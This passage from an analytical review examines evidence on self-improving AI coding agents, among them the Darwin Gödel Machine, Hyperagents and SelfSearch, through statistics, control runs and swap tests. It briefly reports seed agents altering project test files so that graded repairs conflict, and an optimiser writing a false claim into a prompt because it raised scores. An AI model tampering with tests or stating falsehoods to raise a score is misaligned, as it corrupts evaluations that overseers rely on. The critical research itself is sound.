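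The simulated SWE-bench runs also vary widely, with an implied standard deviation of 8 or 9 points in their best scores. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, one run of the full system would beat another by 11 points or more nearly a fifth of the time. The actual variation may be smaller, since the three full-system runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but the benchmarks are too different for a firm comparison.

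He presents the simulation only as a check that selection is sufficient to explain the scores, and it can't show more than that. Its inputs come from the same runs it reproduces, so a close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The match is almost guaranteed for the run with no archive, because he set the real effect of every edit to zero. A simulation with a small positive average effect might fit the other two runs just as well. The run with no archive does limit how large that average could be, because every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, so useful edits would have added up. If edits had gained more than about half a point each, the best score would probably have passed the 23.3% it reached. But the editors in that run never got much better than the seed agent, so this limit is weak evidence about the strong editors that appeared late in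 the full system.

### Keeping its own code editable

Viability is the share of edit attempts that yield a working agent. On SWE-bench, He counted 49% for the full system and 33% for the fixed editor, a gap that appeared only in the second half of the run. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

| SWE-bench run | Viability, first half | Viability, second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 43% | 55% |
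| Fixed editor | 42% | 23% |

The fixed editor did worse as the agents it edited got better. Across both benchmarks, its odds of producing a working child were about 6.5 times lower when the parent scored 20 points higher. Self-editing agents showed no such decline. The logs don't establish why, but overwriting whole files, as the seed agent does, becomes harder as the files grow.

Self-editing alone didn't bring high viability. Agents in the run with no archive also edited themselves, but Zhang and colleagues report a viability of 32.5% for it, the same as for the fixed editor. The agents in that run never scored much above the seed agent, so they may have been equally poor editors. Of the three runs, only the full system had competition between lines of agents that edited themselves. An agent that is bad at editing its own code leaves few working children, and its line tends to die out.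 With a fixed editor, an agent's editing skill has no effect on how many working children it leaves.

It's debatable whether this counts as self-improvement. The case for counting it is that any improvement procedure has to turn attempts into working versions, and an editor that succeeds half the time is more useful than one that succeeds a quarter of the time. The advantage also came from the agents' own changes to their code, as the DGM's designers had hoped.

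But the fixed editor's viability fell by 19 points between the halves, while the full system's rose by 12. With about 40 attempts in each half, a 12-point rise is close to one standard error. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that self-editing agents kept pace with their own changing code than the claim that they became better editors. He compares this to mutational robustness in biology, where a population evolves towards forms that survive mutation more often, although the mutations themselves get no better.

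The benefit is also limited, because an editor that starts with a 43% yield can raise it at most 2.3-fold, whereas improvements to the edits themselves could in principle keep accumulating. A designer could get the same benefit by running more attempts. The fixed editor finished with about 15 fewer working agents than the full system, and at its second-half rate it would have needed about 65 more attempts to catch up. No one has compared the two at equal numbers of working agents, which would show whether self-editing had any other advantage.

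Self-editing has a real advantage, then, because the agent keeps itself editable, but this isn't the compounding that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which better coding agents make better changes to themselves. In the re-analysis, edits by higher-scoring agents did not raise the score by more than edits by lower-scoring ones, and the average change in score fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. This isn't conclusive either, because a strong agent has fewer easy improvements left, so a better editor could still make smaller gains.

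### Changing what the editor sees

The logs record what followed from each failure that o1 read, but not what would have happened if o1 had read a different one. Rerunning a whole loop with different feedback isn't a clean test, because an early change affects everything after it. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) recommends freezing a run at one point and varying only the feedback there. Two studies with small models used much the same method.

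In the first, the model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories by following a short set of written instructions, which it also edited. It scored 79.4% with the clean starting instructions and 53.3% with a second starting version that added three bad rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Before each edit, the model saw one randomly chosen failure with its correct answer, only the name of a weak category, or nothing.

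| What the editor saw | Score change, clean instructions | Score change, instructions with bad rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A failed question and its answer | −19.0 points (27 edits) | +5.4 points (28 edits) |
| The name of a weak category | −38.4 points (6 edits) | −1.2 points (6 edits) |
| Nothing | −35.4 points (3 edits) | −12.4 points (4 edits) |

Here the feedback clearly guided the edits. Edits that started from the clean instructions fixed the failed question used as feedback 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time. With the bad rules, the figures were 61% and 24%. The measure can evidently detect when feedback guides edits, even though it showed no sign of this in the DGM's logs.

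Yet most edits to the clean instructions did more harm than good. More than half of the newly broken answers failed because the edited instructions led the model to exceed the length limit, omit the answer line or use the wrong format. Even with more lenient scoring and extra room to finish, the average loss was 9.8 points. The editor also misdiagnosed some failures. One bad rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In six of the 12 cases of this kind, the editor attributed the error to the model not following the rule, and none of the 12 edits fixed the problem.

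He wrote down his hypotheses before the second study, moved the answer format to where the editor couldn't change it, and added a second small model, Phi-4-mini. This time he kept the target failure the same and varied the evidence shown to the editor, which was the target failure itself, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category. The editor could rewrite either all the instructions or one section chosen for it. He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's database by writing short Python programs. These programs call a library of helper functions that the editor can change, and he planted three bugs in one version of the library.

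Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often when given the target's own failure than when given a matched failure from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). The difference was 7 points for Phi-4-mini, which was not statistically significant, and −0.8 points for the tool-using agent (interval −5.3 to 3.6).

Little of this carried over to the scores on held-out questions, which played no part in the edits. The figures are average changes in points.

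| Agent and scope of the edit | Saw the target's failure | Saw a failure from the same category | Saw a failure from another category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, all instructions | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one section | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, all instructions | +2.1 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, one section | −0.4 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Tool-using agent, everything editable | +4.4 | +4.9 | +5.1 |
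| Tool-using agent, one part | +11.2 | +11.1 | +6.6 |

Qwen3-4B's 20-point advantage on the target had no visible effect on new questions. Phi-4-mini's figures vary more, but its score moved by up to 4 points even when only the whitespace in its instructions changed.

The last row shows why the tool-using agent had no directedness by this measure. Its failures within a category came from the same bugs, so the editor learned as much from any of them as from the target. Feedback still mattered a good deal, because the gain on new questions fell from about 11 points to 6.6 when the editor saw a failure from another category.

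Some of that success came from outside help, however. When the tool-using agent's editor could change only one part, He chose the part using his knowledge of the bug. Qwen3-4B had similar help. When it was shown an irrelevant failure and had access to all the instructions, its edits fixed 8% of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had spoiled. With the same kind of feedback but access only to the arithmetic section, its edits fixed 65%, so telling the editor where to look improved the result more than showing it a relevant failure did.

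Loops of eight edits gave similar results. He compared two loops of his own with *GEPA* (2025), a prompt optimiser in which a language model reads records of attempts and revises the prompt. When they started from the version with the rounding rule, his loops gained 14.5 and 13.3 points on held-out questions and GEPA gained 14.4, all by removing the rule. When they started from clean instructions, none gained a full point. The models were small and the runs few, but the results suggest that a loop's gain can depend more on whether the starting agent has a flaw worth fixing than on how the loop works.

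### Wrong answers as feedback

A harsher control gives the editor false feedback. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with made-up operators. In each round, the model answered three training questions, saw the answer key and revised its own prompt. In some runs, the researchers replaced the answer key with wrong answers, for instance by adding a random number to the correct result in arithmetic. In others, they left the key out. After ten rounds, they measured the model's accuracy on separate test questions.

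Across 12 comparisons, wrong answers never led to significantly lower accuracy than correct ones. The p-values ranged from 0.20 to 0.94, well above the threshold of 0.0125. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles. For science and arithmetic, asking the model to improve the prompt without giving it any examples was enough to beat the original prompt.

These results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The main comparisons had 30 runs on each side, which gives a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The other comparisons, which tested several candidate prompts in each round and kept the best, had only five runs on each side and a 12% chance of detecting the same difference.

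Melcer and colleagues think that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or answering concisely, and that it needs no correct answers to do so. False feedback even helped produce one of their best prompts for the logic puzzles. The right answer for one character in a puzzle was "unknown", but another model, acting as a critic, wrote that the puzzle had a definite solution. The optimiser then wrote a prompt stating that these puzzles always have definite answers and that the model should never accept "unknown" too early. The claim about definite answers is false, but the prompt raised the score because the model had usually stopped reasoning too soon when it answered "unknown".

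In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, generating five new prompts each round and keeping the best brought a significant gain over accepting every revision, but testing a single new prompt and keeping it only if it scored better did not. The benefit of selection therefore seems to have come from having more candidates to choose from, rather than from rejecting revisions that scored no better. Similarly, the full DGM had more working agents to choose from than the fixed editor.

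*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses placebo feedback to study a loop in which a model writes test inputs meant to expose faulty programs. After each round, the model receives feedback on which faulty programs each input caught. The placebo kept the format, the number of rounds and the overall counts, but shuffled which input had caught which program. Compared with independent attempts without feedback, real feedback lowered one model's detection rate by 6.1 points and raised another's by 2.7. The placebo changed the same rates by −6.2 and +3.2 points. Nearly all of the effect came from the format and the general information about progress.

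On a second set of tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for one of the two models. The lead disappeared when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable test inputs, so it was probably due to how many candidates survived, as with viability in the DGM. They designed the placebo after seeing the first results, and they consider the value of detailed feedback unresolved.

The best evidence that feedback matters comes from stronger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro in a loop that revises an agent's written instructions over up to ten rounds. They varied only whether the editor saw failures, successes or both, and kept the selection rule and number of rounds the same. The loop picked a revised version in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and all 11 versions came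 from runs where the editor saw failures. On spreadsheet tasks, the picked versions gained 29 to 38 points on the test set, while runs where the editor saw only successes changed the score by −2.5, +8.2 and −0.7 points.

Selection can't explain a gap that large, because all the runs used the same selection rule. But the experiment had no condition with irrelevant or scrambled failures, so it shows that seeing failures helped, but not that the details of each failure did. The benefit also varied by benchmark. On a question-answering test, runs that saw only successes did about as well as the others. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of failures helping more than successes. One revision based on a failed question raised a prompt's accuracy from 74% to 89%, and one based on a correctly answered question lowered it to 39%. But after 12 rounds of revising from failures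 alone, accuracy had fallen back to 73%.

The DGM's coding agent has less information than any of these editors, because it sees only o1's general proposal, not the failure. *MoMHa* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback for a harness editor. The best accuracy during the search was 57% with full records of the agent's attempts, 41% with scores alone, and 35% with scores and a written summary. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong, and so may o1's proposals. The lack of directedness could come from how the DGM passes on a failure, and an agent that read its own logs might do better. Giving o1 the log of an unrelated agent's failure in some rounds would test how much the diagnosis contributes, but none of these studies tried that on the DGM.

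## Hyperagents and SelfSearch: testing whether the editor itself improved

The DGM's fixed-editor control couldn't show how much an agent gains by improving itself unaided, because o1 diagnosed the failures in both runs. Two later systems work without a separate model to diagnose failures, and their designers examined the editor more closely. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared editors from finished runs with the starting editor on a new kind of task. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) let an agent edit itself for ten rounds without seeing any benchmark scores, then repeated the search with a fixed editor. The Hyperagents experiment gives good evidence that the editor improved, though perhaps mainly at getting a broken agent to work. In SelfSearch, the difference between the two searches is a handful of tasks.

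### Task agent and editor in one program

Jenny Zhang, who also led the DGM work, published Hyperagents in March 2026 and revised the paper in November. The DGM's assumption that a better task agent is also a better editor is plausible only because both jobs are programming. For example, learning to write better poetry doesn't teach an agent to rewrite its own code.

A hyperagent is one Python program that contains both a task agent and an editor. The editor can change any part of the program, including its own code and prompt, so the editor can improve even if the task agent's skills are useless for editing. Zhang and colleagues' full system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and uses a similar rule for choosing parents. The editor can't change the tests, the task data or the language models, and in the main experiments it can't change the rule for choosing parents either.

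The seed program is very simple. Its task agent sends the task to a model once and returns the reply. Its editor has a shell and a tool for viewing and changing files. The editor's entire prompt is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by a file path. The editor's code also receives the location of earlier test results, but the prompt doesn't mention them.

Later editors filled this gap themselves. One added a function that reads recent result files and puts the success rate and error messages into the editor's prompt. Others added a record of scores over time and a file of notes for future edits. In one note, an editor described version 55 as the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh and version 64 as better balanced, and recommended combining them. In another, an editor wrote that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers and attributed this to an over-correction in the previous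 version.

### The fixed-editor control over five runs

DGM-H worked on two tasks at once. In paper review, GPT-4o read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements as the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the agent had to write a reward function for training the robot to walk forward. In the final test, it had to write a new one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did all the editing.

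The fixed-editor control for DGM-H covers diagnosis as well as implementation, unlike the DGM's, because the DGM-H editor also decides what to change. Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, with 100 edit attempts per run. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Run | Paper review | Robot reward design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
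| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

With five runs, a bootstrap interval for the median stretches from the worst run to the best. The brackets therefore show that every run of the full system beat every fixed-editor run on both tasks. If the two versions were equally good, a split this clean would occur about once in 126 times. This is much better evidence than the DGM's single run of each version on SWE-bench.

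On the robot task, the worst run of the full system beat the best fixed-editor run by only 0.007. That fixed-editor run scored 0.348, the same as a simple reward based directly on the robot's height. Rewards from the full system nearly always taught the robot to jump, which scores higher than standing tall. At the median, the fixed editor achieved about half of the full system's gain on this task, a little less than its share in the DGM.

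Zhang and colleagues report no fixed-editor control run for programming. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, DGM-H rose from 14% to a median of 34%, close to the DGM's result.

A separate experiment tested another way for the system to improve its own search. The system first chose parents at random, and the agents could rewrite the selection rule. The median score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. The agents reinvented well-known search methods, but there is no sign that they improved on the human-written rule.

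### How much of the gain is the answer format

The seed agent scored 0.0 in paper review because its replies were not in the format that the scoring program required. The score doesn't mean that GPT-4o is incapable of judging papers, since guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time. One edit in the best agent's ancestry added an instruction to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject", in lower case.

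An edit like that can raise the score a lot. In one case, an agent accepted 99% of the papers and still scored 0.49. By that measure, about 0.5 of the full system's 0.710 came from giving answers in a usable form, and about 0.2 from judging papers better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the interface.

The fixed editor's best run reached only 0.130, well below chance, so evidently none of its five runs produced an agent that reliably answered in the right form. The comparison therefore shows that self-editing helped get a broken reviewer working, but it can't show whether later editors were also better at improving a reviewer that already worked.

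The format problem may have lowered the fixed editor's robot scores too. Each new agent first took a small set of tasks of both kinds. If it got none of the ten paper reviews right, it scored zero on all remaining tests of both kinds without taking them. An agent with an excellent reward function but badly formatted reviews therefore lost half of its robot score, which made it less likely to become a parent.

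Claude 4.5 Sonnet probably failed to fix an answer format in 100 attempts because the seed editor's prompt didn't mention that there were any results to look at. Learning to consult the results improved the editor, and the agents made this change without being asked. But a person could have made the same improvement by adding one sentence to the prompt. No run gave the fixed editor that sentence, so we don't know how much of its disadvantage would remain. One clue is that a DGM variant with a hand-customised diagnosis prompt reached 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly below the full system.

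### Measuring an editor by what it achieves in 50 attempts

A final score mixes the editor's skill with all the task-agent code that a run has accumulated. To measure the editor separately, Zhang and colleagues define a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. Let $M$ be an editor, $A$ a starting task agent, $\mathcal{G}$ the procedure for choosing parents and producing new agents, and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of tasks. Then

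$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M,A,\mathcal{G},\mathcal{T})=\max_{A'\in\mathcal{A}^{(k)}}\mathrm{score}(A',\mathcal{T})-\mathrm{score}(A,\mathcal{T})$$

where $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ contains the agents that $M$ produces in $k$ attempts, starting from $A$ and continuing from its descendants. The editor stays frozen throughout. Taking the highest test score, as the formula does, would reward luck. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best agent on separate validation questions and then measuring its gain on the test questions.

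They applied this measure to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems with a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, a task that none of the editors had seen. The grading model was o4-mini, and the test had 100 questions. Each of the five finished runs on paper review and robot rewards supplied one agent. To separate each agent's editor from its task agent, the researchers removed either the edits to the editor or the edits to the task agent from its ancestry. They then ran 50 attempts with each combination and restored the original editor before every attempt.

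| Carried over from the earlier run | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Editor only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Comparing the runs that carried over only the editor with those that carried over neither part amounts to a swap test. Both sets of runs use the same starting task agent, model and number of attempts, so the editor is the only planned difference. The worst run with an evolved editor gained 0.55, while the best run with the seed editor gained 0.13. The old task agent can't explain the difference, because neither set of runs carried it over.

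The runs that inherited only the task agent test another possible explanation, that evolution had produced task agents that were easier to improve. Inheriting the task agent helped little at the median, but one of the five runs gained 0.56, so it can occasionally make a large difference even with the seed editor.

The experiment is also more complete than the DGM's set of controls, because it tests all four combinations of old and new editors and task agents. An evolved editor adds 0.62 with the seed task agent and 0.53 with the evolved one, so the result hardly depends on how the credit is divided between editor and task agent.

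### What the transfer test leaves open

The mathematics grader also started at 0.0 because its answers had the wrong format. The 20 runs in the table fall into two groups: 11 gained 0.54 or more, and nine gained 0.19 or less. Each run seems to have either produced a working grader or failed to. If so, the test mostly measures how reliably an editor can find and fix a basic fault. An editor that reads the test results would soon notice that every answer was failing, while the seed editor would have to find the problem by chance.

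The gains were much smaller when the starting grader already worked. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred editor a published human-designed grader, and after 200 attempts the score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three questions out of 100. They didn't repeat this with the seed editor, so there is no direct evidence that evolved editors are better at this harder kind of improvement.

The choice of which agents to transfer also matters. Each run had made 100 edit attempts, and the researchers picked the agent whose descendants had improved most. For agent $i$ they calculated

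$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations from $i$ to $j$. Improvements that appeared sooner count for more, and only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

This choice used scores on the old tasks, so it didn't tune the result to mathematics grading. But the result shows only that each run contained at least one much better editor, not that editors improved steadily during the run. The formula also favours agents with low scores, since their descendants have more room to improve. Those descendants edited themselves, so a later descendant's gain may owe little to the agent credited with it. Transferring a few random agents from early, middle and late in each run would show whether editing skill rose over time.

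The test also did not equalize computation across editors. Each editor had 50 attempts, but an evolved editor could use more model calls per attempt, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues describe comparisons at equal computation as a natural extension.

A second experiment tested whether these gains compound by letting the editors keep rewriting themselves while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 attempts, the median score was 0.640 (interval 0.550–0.720) for runs that began with transferred agents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that began with the seed agent. The intervals mostly overlap, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The transferred agents seem to have started ahead, but the seed agent nearly caught up once it could edit its own editor.

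Comparing the two experiments makes the case for compounding look even weaker. Transferred agents with a frozen editor reached 0.630 after 50 attempts. With another 150 attempts and the freedom to improve the editor further, they reached 0.640, which is one more question out of 100. If better editors readily produced still better editors, the gain should have been larger. A ceiling may have hidden some of the effect, since the human-designed grader scored only 0.670 on these questions. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

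### SelfSearch: editing without benchmark scores

SelfSearch, published in September 2026, removes benchmark scores from the loop. Its seed agent is adapted from the DGM's, with the same shell tool and whole-file editor. In each round, the agent gets an editable copy of itself and detailed records of earlier self-editing attempts. It looks for difficulties in those records, such as output too long to read, and changes its code to deal with them. It can run checks on its own code, but it sees no benchmark tasks or results. The idea is that reading unfamiliar code, changing it and checking the change are also useful skills for programming tasks.

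Two lines of agents evolve side by side for ten rounds. The "capability" line is instructed to develop new tools and procedures, and the "adaptive" line to develop better ways to change course when something fails. Each line can read both lines' records from the previous round. Yang and colleagues test the last agent in each line, even if an earlier one might have scored better. The search never selects agents by score, so selection on noisy scores can't explain the gains.

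Yang and colleagues still wrote the two sets of instructions themselves, and they refined the goals and design advice over several pilot searches, though without testing the pilot agents on benchmarks. The agent that edits and the agent that takes the tests share only their code and run on different models. GPT-5.6 Sol edits and GPT-5.6 Luna does the tasks, or DeepSeek V4 Pro edits and DeepSeek V4 Flash does the tasks. Some of the gain over the seed agent could therefore come from knowledge passed from one model to another, as in ADAS. This can't explain differences between the search and its controls, because the controls use the same pairs of models.

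There are two controls. In the fixed-editor run, the seed agent remains the editor and can still read the records of earlier rounds. In the no-record run, each new agent takes over the editing but can't see those records. Yang and colleagues report percentages on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which the table converts into tasks solved. Each total is out of 240 because it combines the results of two final agents or, for the seed agent, counts its single result twice.

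| Run | GPT-5.6: capability, adaptive | Total | DeepSeek V4: capability, adaptive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed agent | 90 | 180 | 98 | 196 |
| No records | 90, 88 | 178 | 99, 102 | 201 |
| Fixed editor | 88, 91 | 179 | 99, 102 | 201 |
| Full search | 93, 90 | 183 | 104, 104 | 208 |

With the DeepSeek models, the full search beat the fixed editor by 2.9 percentage points, or seven outcomes out of 240. With the GPT models, it led by 1.7 points, or four outcomes. Removing the records lowered the score by seven outcomes with DeepSeek and five with GPT.

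Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The seed agent and each of the final agents got different results on 11 or 12 of the 120 tasks, and the seed agent did better on many of them. If two equally good pairs of agents also differed on a tenth of their outcomes, the gap between their totals would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24}$, or roughly five outcomes. A lead of seven is about 1.4 standard deviations, and a lead of four is less than one.

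This calculation leaves out the variation between searches. Each condition had only one search, and the two lines in it were not independent because they read each other's records. Repeating the searches would have been cheap, since the full searches cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek, and testing both final agents on the 120 tasks cost another $2 to $4. Yang and colleagues call for further work on how consistently the gains appear in independent searches.

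The GPT models were also a poor choice for finding the source of a gain on SWE-bench Verified, since the full search solved only three more tasks out of 240 than the seed agent. The gain was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the GPT capability agent solved ten more tasks and rose from 43.8% to 55.1%. But Yang and colleagues report the controls only for SWE-bench Verified.

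The new tool that the agents used most on benchmark tasks replaces an exact piece of text in a file, which the seed agent's file editor couldn't do. The final agents used it on more than 90% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. In three of the four lines of agents, the tool appeared in the first round, while the seed agent was still doing the editing, so whatever it contributed to the score didn't require an improved editor.

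Some later tools were meant to help with editing. In round 6, a GPT agent built a reader for long records of earlier edits, and later agents refined it until round 10. The final GPT agents didn't use it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. It may well have made them better editors, but benchmark scores don't directly measure that. Yang and colleagues didn't run a swap test, which would be a better check because the final agent and the seed agent would each edit a fresh copy of the seed for the same number of rounds.

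### Two definitions of a better improver

Researchers have recently tried to say exactly what a system must do to count as improving its own ability to improve. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines it in terms of work, such as the number of computing steps. Let $r_t$ be a system, $r_{t+1}$ its successor, and $w_r(q)$ the least work that system $r$ needs to produce an improvement of size $q$. There is positive recursive gain if $r_t$ helped to make $r_{t+1}$ and

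$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q) < w_{r_t}(q)$$

with the same limit on outside information for both. The successor also qualifies if it can produce a larger improvement than $r_t$ could with the same work and information. To establish that $r_t$ helped, an experimenter must show that changing some part of it changes how the successor is made. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive improvement" for gains that continue over several generations, under the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

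The size of an improvement is measured relative to the system that produces it, because a fixed target gets closer as a system improves. If one agent scores 40% and its successor scores 48%, the successor can probably reach 50% more easily, but that doesn't make it better at producing an improvement of a given size.

The Hyperagents transfer test nearly meets the second form of this definition. It shows a larger improvement from the same number of attempts, but attempts are a loose measure of work. An editor that gained 0.62 by using many times more computation per attempt might not be more efficient. The test also compares the seed editor with only one chosen descendant, so it can't show that the gain continued from generation to generation.

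*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a second definition, which distinguishes a robot's learning procedure from the improver that revises it. Suppose a robot keeps dropping objects because the program that judges its attempts counts a slipping grip as a success. That program is part of the learning procedure. The improver is whatever rewrites it, and the improver may keep notes on which earlier repairs worked.

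Two conditions must then hold. The first is that the notes make the improver better at handling new failures. The second is that the notes also help the improver to make its own next improvement. In symbols, $I^{K}$ is an improver with knowledge $K$, where $K_0$ is its knowledge before earlier repairs and $K_1$ its knowledge after them. $F$ is a set of new failures, and $J$ is the performance of a robot trained with the procedure that the improver produces for them. The first condition is

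$$J\bigl(I^{K_1}(F)\bigr) > J\bigl(I^{K_0}(F)\bigr)$$

For the second, let $\rho_K(I,H)$ be the improver that results when $I$ revises itself using new repair histories $H$ and knowledge $K$. The condition is

$$J\bigl(\rho_{K_1}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\bigr) > \max\bigl\{J\bigl(I^{K_1}(F)\bigr),\; J\bigl(\rho_{K_0}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\bigr)\bigr\}$$

The revised improver must beat its unrevised parent to show that the revision helped. It must also beat a version revised without the knowledge acquired from earlier repairs, to show that this knowledge contributed to the gain.

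Luo and colleagues call the run that withholds this knowledge a frozen-knowledge control. A fixed-editor control instead restores the whole seed editor. Beating a fixed editor shows that changing the editor helped, but not which of the things the editor acquired was responsible. For DGM-H, a frozen-knowledge control could run the same evolved editor with and without its file of notes.

SelfSearch's no-record run is similar but not equivalent. Its agents still inherited tools and instructions from earlier rounds, which also contain knowledge. They also went without records for the whole search, so by the end their code differed from the full search's in many other ways. A cleaner comparison would test one finished editor with and without the records.

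By these standards, the Hyperagents transfer test supports a more modest claim, which Luo and colleagues call procedure improvement. The evolved editor improved the same starting agent more than the seed editor did. In the test it improved only graders, not other editors, so the second condition remains untested. One test would be to have the evolved and seed editors each revise the same third editor, then compare what the two revised editors achieve in 50 attempts on new tasks.

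Luo and colleagues found no robot study that isolates a recursive gain either. One system in their review, HARBOR, keeps a memory of lessons from designing rewards for simulated robots. With that memory, it redesigned the reward for stacking three cubes in 30 minutes instead of four hours. But the task was the same as before, and there was no run with the memory frozen, so HARBOR may simply have reused what worked the last time.

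## Using the same model as editor and task agent, and swapping the editor's model

In ADAS, the DGM and SelfSearch, the gains could have come from a stronger model passing knowledge to the task agent. Using the same model to edit the harness and solve the tasks rules this out. Swapping only the editor's model measures how much a stronger editor adds. Experiments of both kinds show that some models can greatly improve their own harnesses without a stronger helper, but the results conflict on how much the editor's strength matters.

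### Reading the grid

The two designs fit into one grid that crosses a weak and a strong editor model with a weak and a strong task model (the language model inside the task agent). In an invented example, the weak model solves 20% of the test tasks before any editing and the strong model solves 60%.

| Editor | Weak task model | Strong task model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 28% (+8) | 66% (+6) |
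| Strong | 38% (+18) | 68% (+8) |

Reading down a column gives the effect of the editor. Replacing the weak editor with the strong one adds 10 points for the weak task model and 2 for the strong one. Reading along a row gives the effect of the task model on the gain: the strong task model gains 2 points less than the weak one with the weak editor, and 10 points less with the strong editor. The interaction is the difference between the two editor effects. If $G(e,t)$ is the gain with editor $e$ and task model $t$, and $w$ and $s$ stand for weak and strong, then

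$$\bigl[G(s,w)-G(w,w)\bigr]-\bigl[G(s,s)-G(w,s)\bigr] = 10-2 = 8$$

You'd expect a positive interaction if the strong editor passes on knowledge, because the strong task model already has that knowledge. But the interaction could also be positive because the strong task model has less room to improve.

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the model edits its own harness, so a stronger model can't have helped. The weak model gains 8 points when it edits its own harness and 18 when the strong model edits it, so 10 of the 18 points depended on the stronger editor. Pairing a weak editor with a strong task model also rules out help from a stronger model, but the editor is then improving another model's harness instead of its own.

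The strong editor is better in both columns, but the two same-model cells both show a gain of 8 points. Going from one of these cells to the other changes the editor and the task model together, and here the two effects cancel out, so comparing only these cells would hide the editor's effect. Many of the studies below report only same-model cells.

### Three editors for one task model

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (August 2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues, a different team from SelfSearch's, swapped the editor while keeping the task model fixed. In their loop, an agent attempts 20 programming tasks, a program and a language model classify its failures, and an editor revises the agent's prompt, memory, tools or automatic reminders. After three rounds, the agent attempts held-out tasks. They compared three editors using Go tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the task model.

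| Editor | Held-out score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (seed agent) | 18.5% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 34.2% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself | 33.3% | +14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% | +17.1 |

DeepSeek's own edits produced 87% of the gain that Sonnet's did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the editor needs only enough ability to follow the instructions and write working edits. They credit most of the gain to the way their system classifies failures and checks the predictions made for each edit.

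The experiment is too small to show that the editors are equally good. The gain from DeepSeek's own edits has a standard error of 7.5 points, while the three editors' scores differ by at most 2.3 points. If a comparison between two editors has a similar error, Sonnet's true advantage over DeepSeek could be from −12 to +17 points. The experiment covers one language and one task model, with one run per editor and three attempts per task.

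The number of attempts is also unclear. Fifty held-out tasks with three attempts each should give 150 results, but every Go score in the main experiments is a multiple of 1/54. The scores for GPT-OSS-20B and Sonnet are not multiples of 1/54, so the editors may not have been compared on the same number of attempts.

Crediting the classification system is plausible but untested, because Yang and colleagues varied only one part of the loop, the editor's model. Their account of what the edits repaired helps explain why a small editor could do so well. The seed agents often changed a project's test files. When the grader added its own hidden tests, the two sets of changes conflicted and a correct repair scored zero. Across all languages and models, 81% of the test tasks that the loop rescued had this problem. A single instruction never to modify test files is enough to prevent it. The designers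 had also written a program that detects this failure and labels it for the editor, so people had already done much of the diagnosis.

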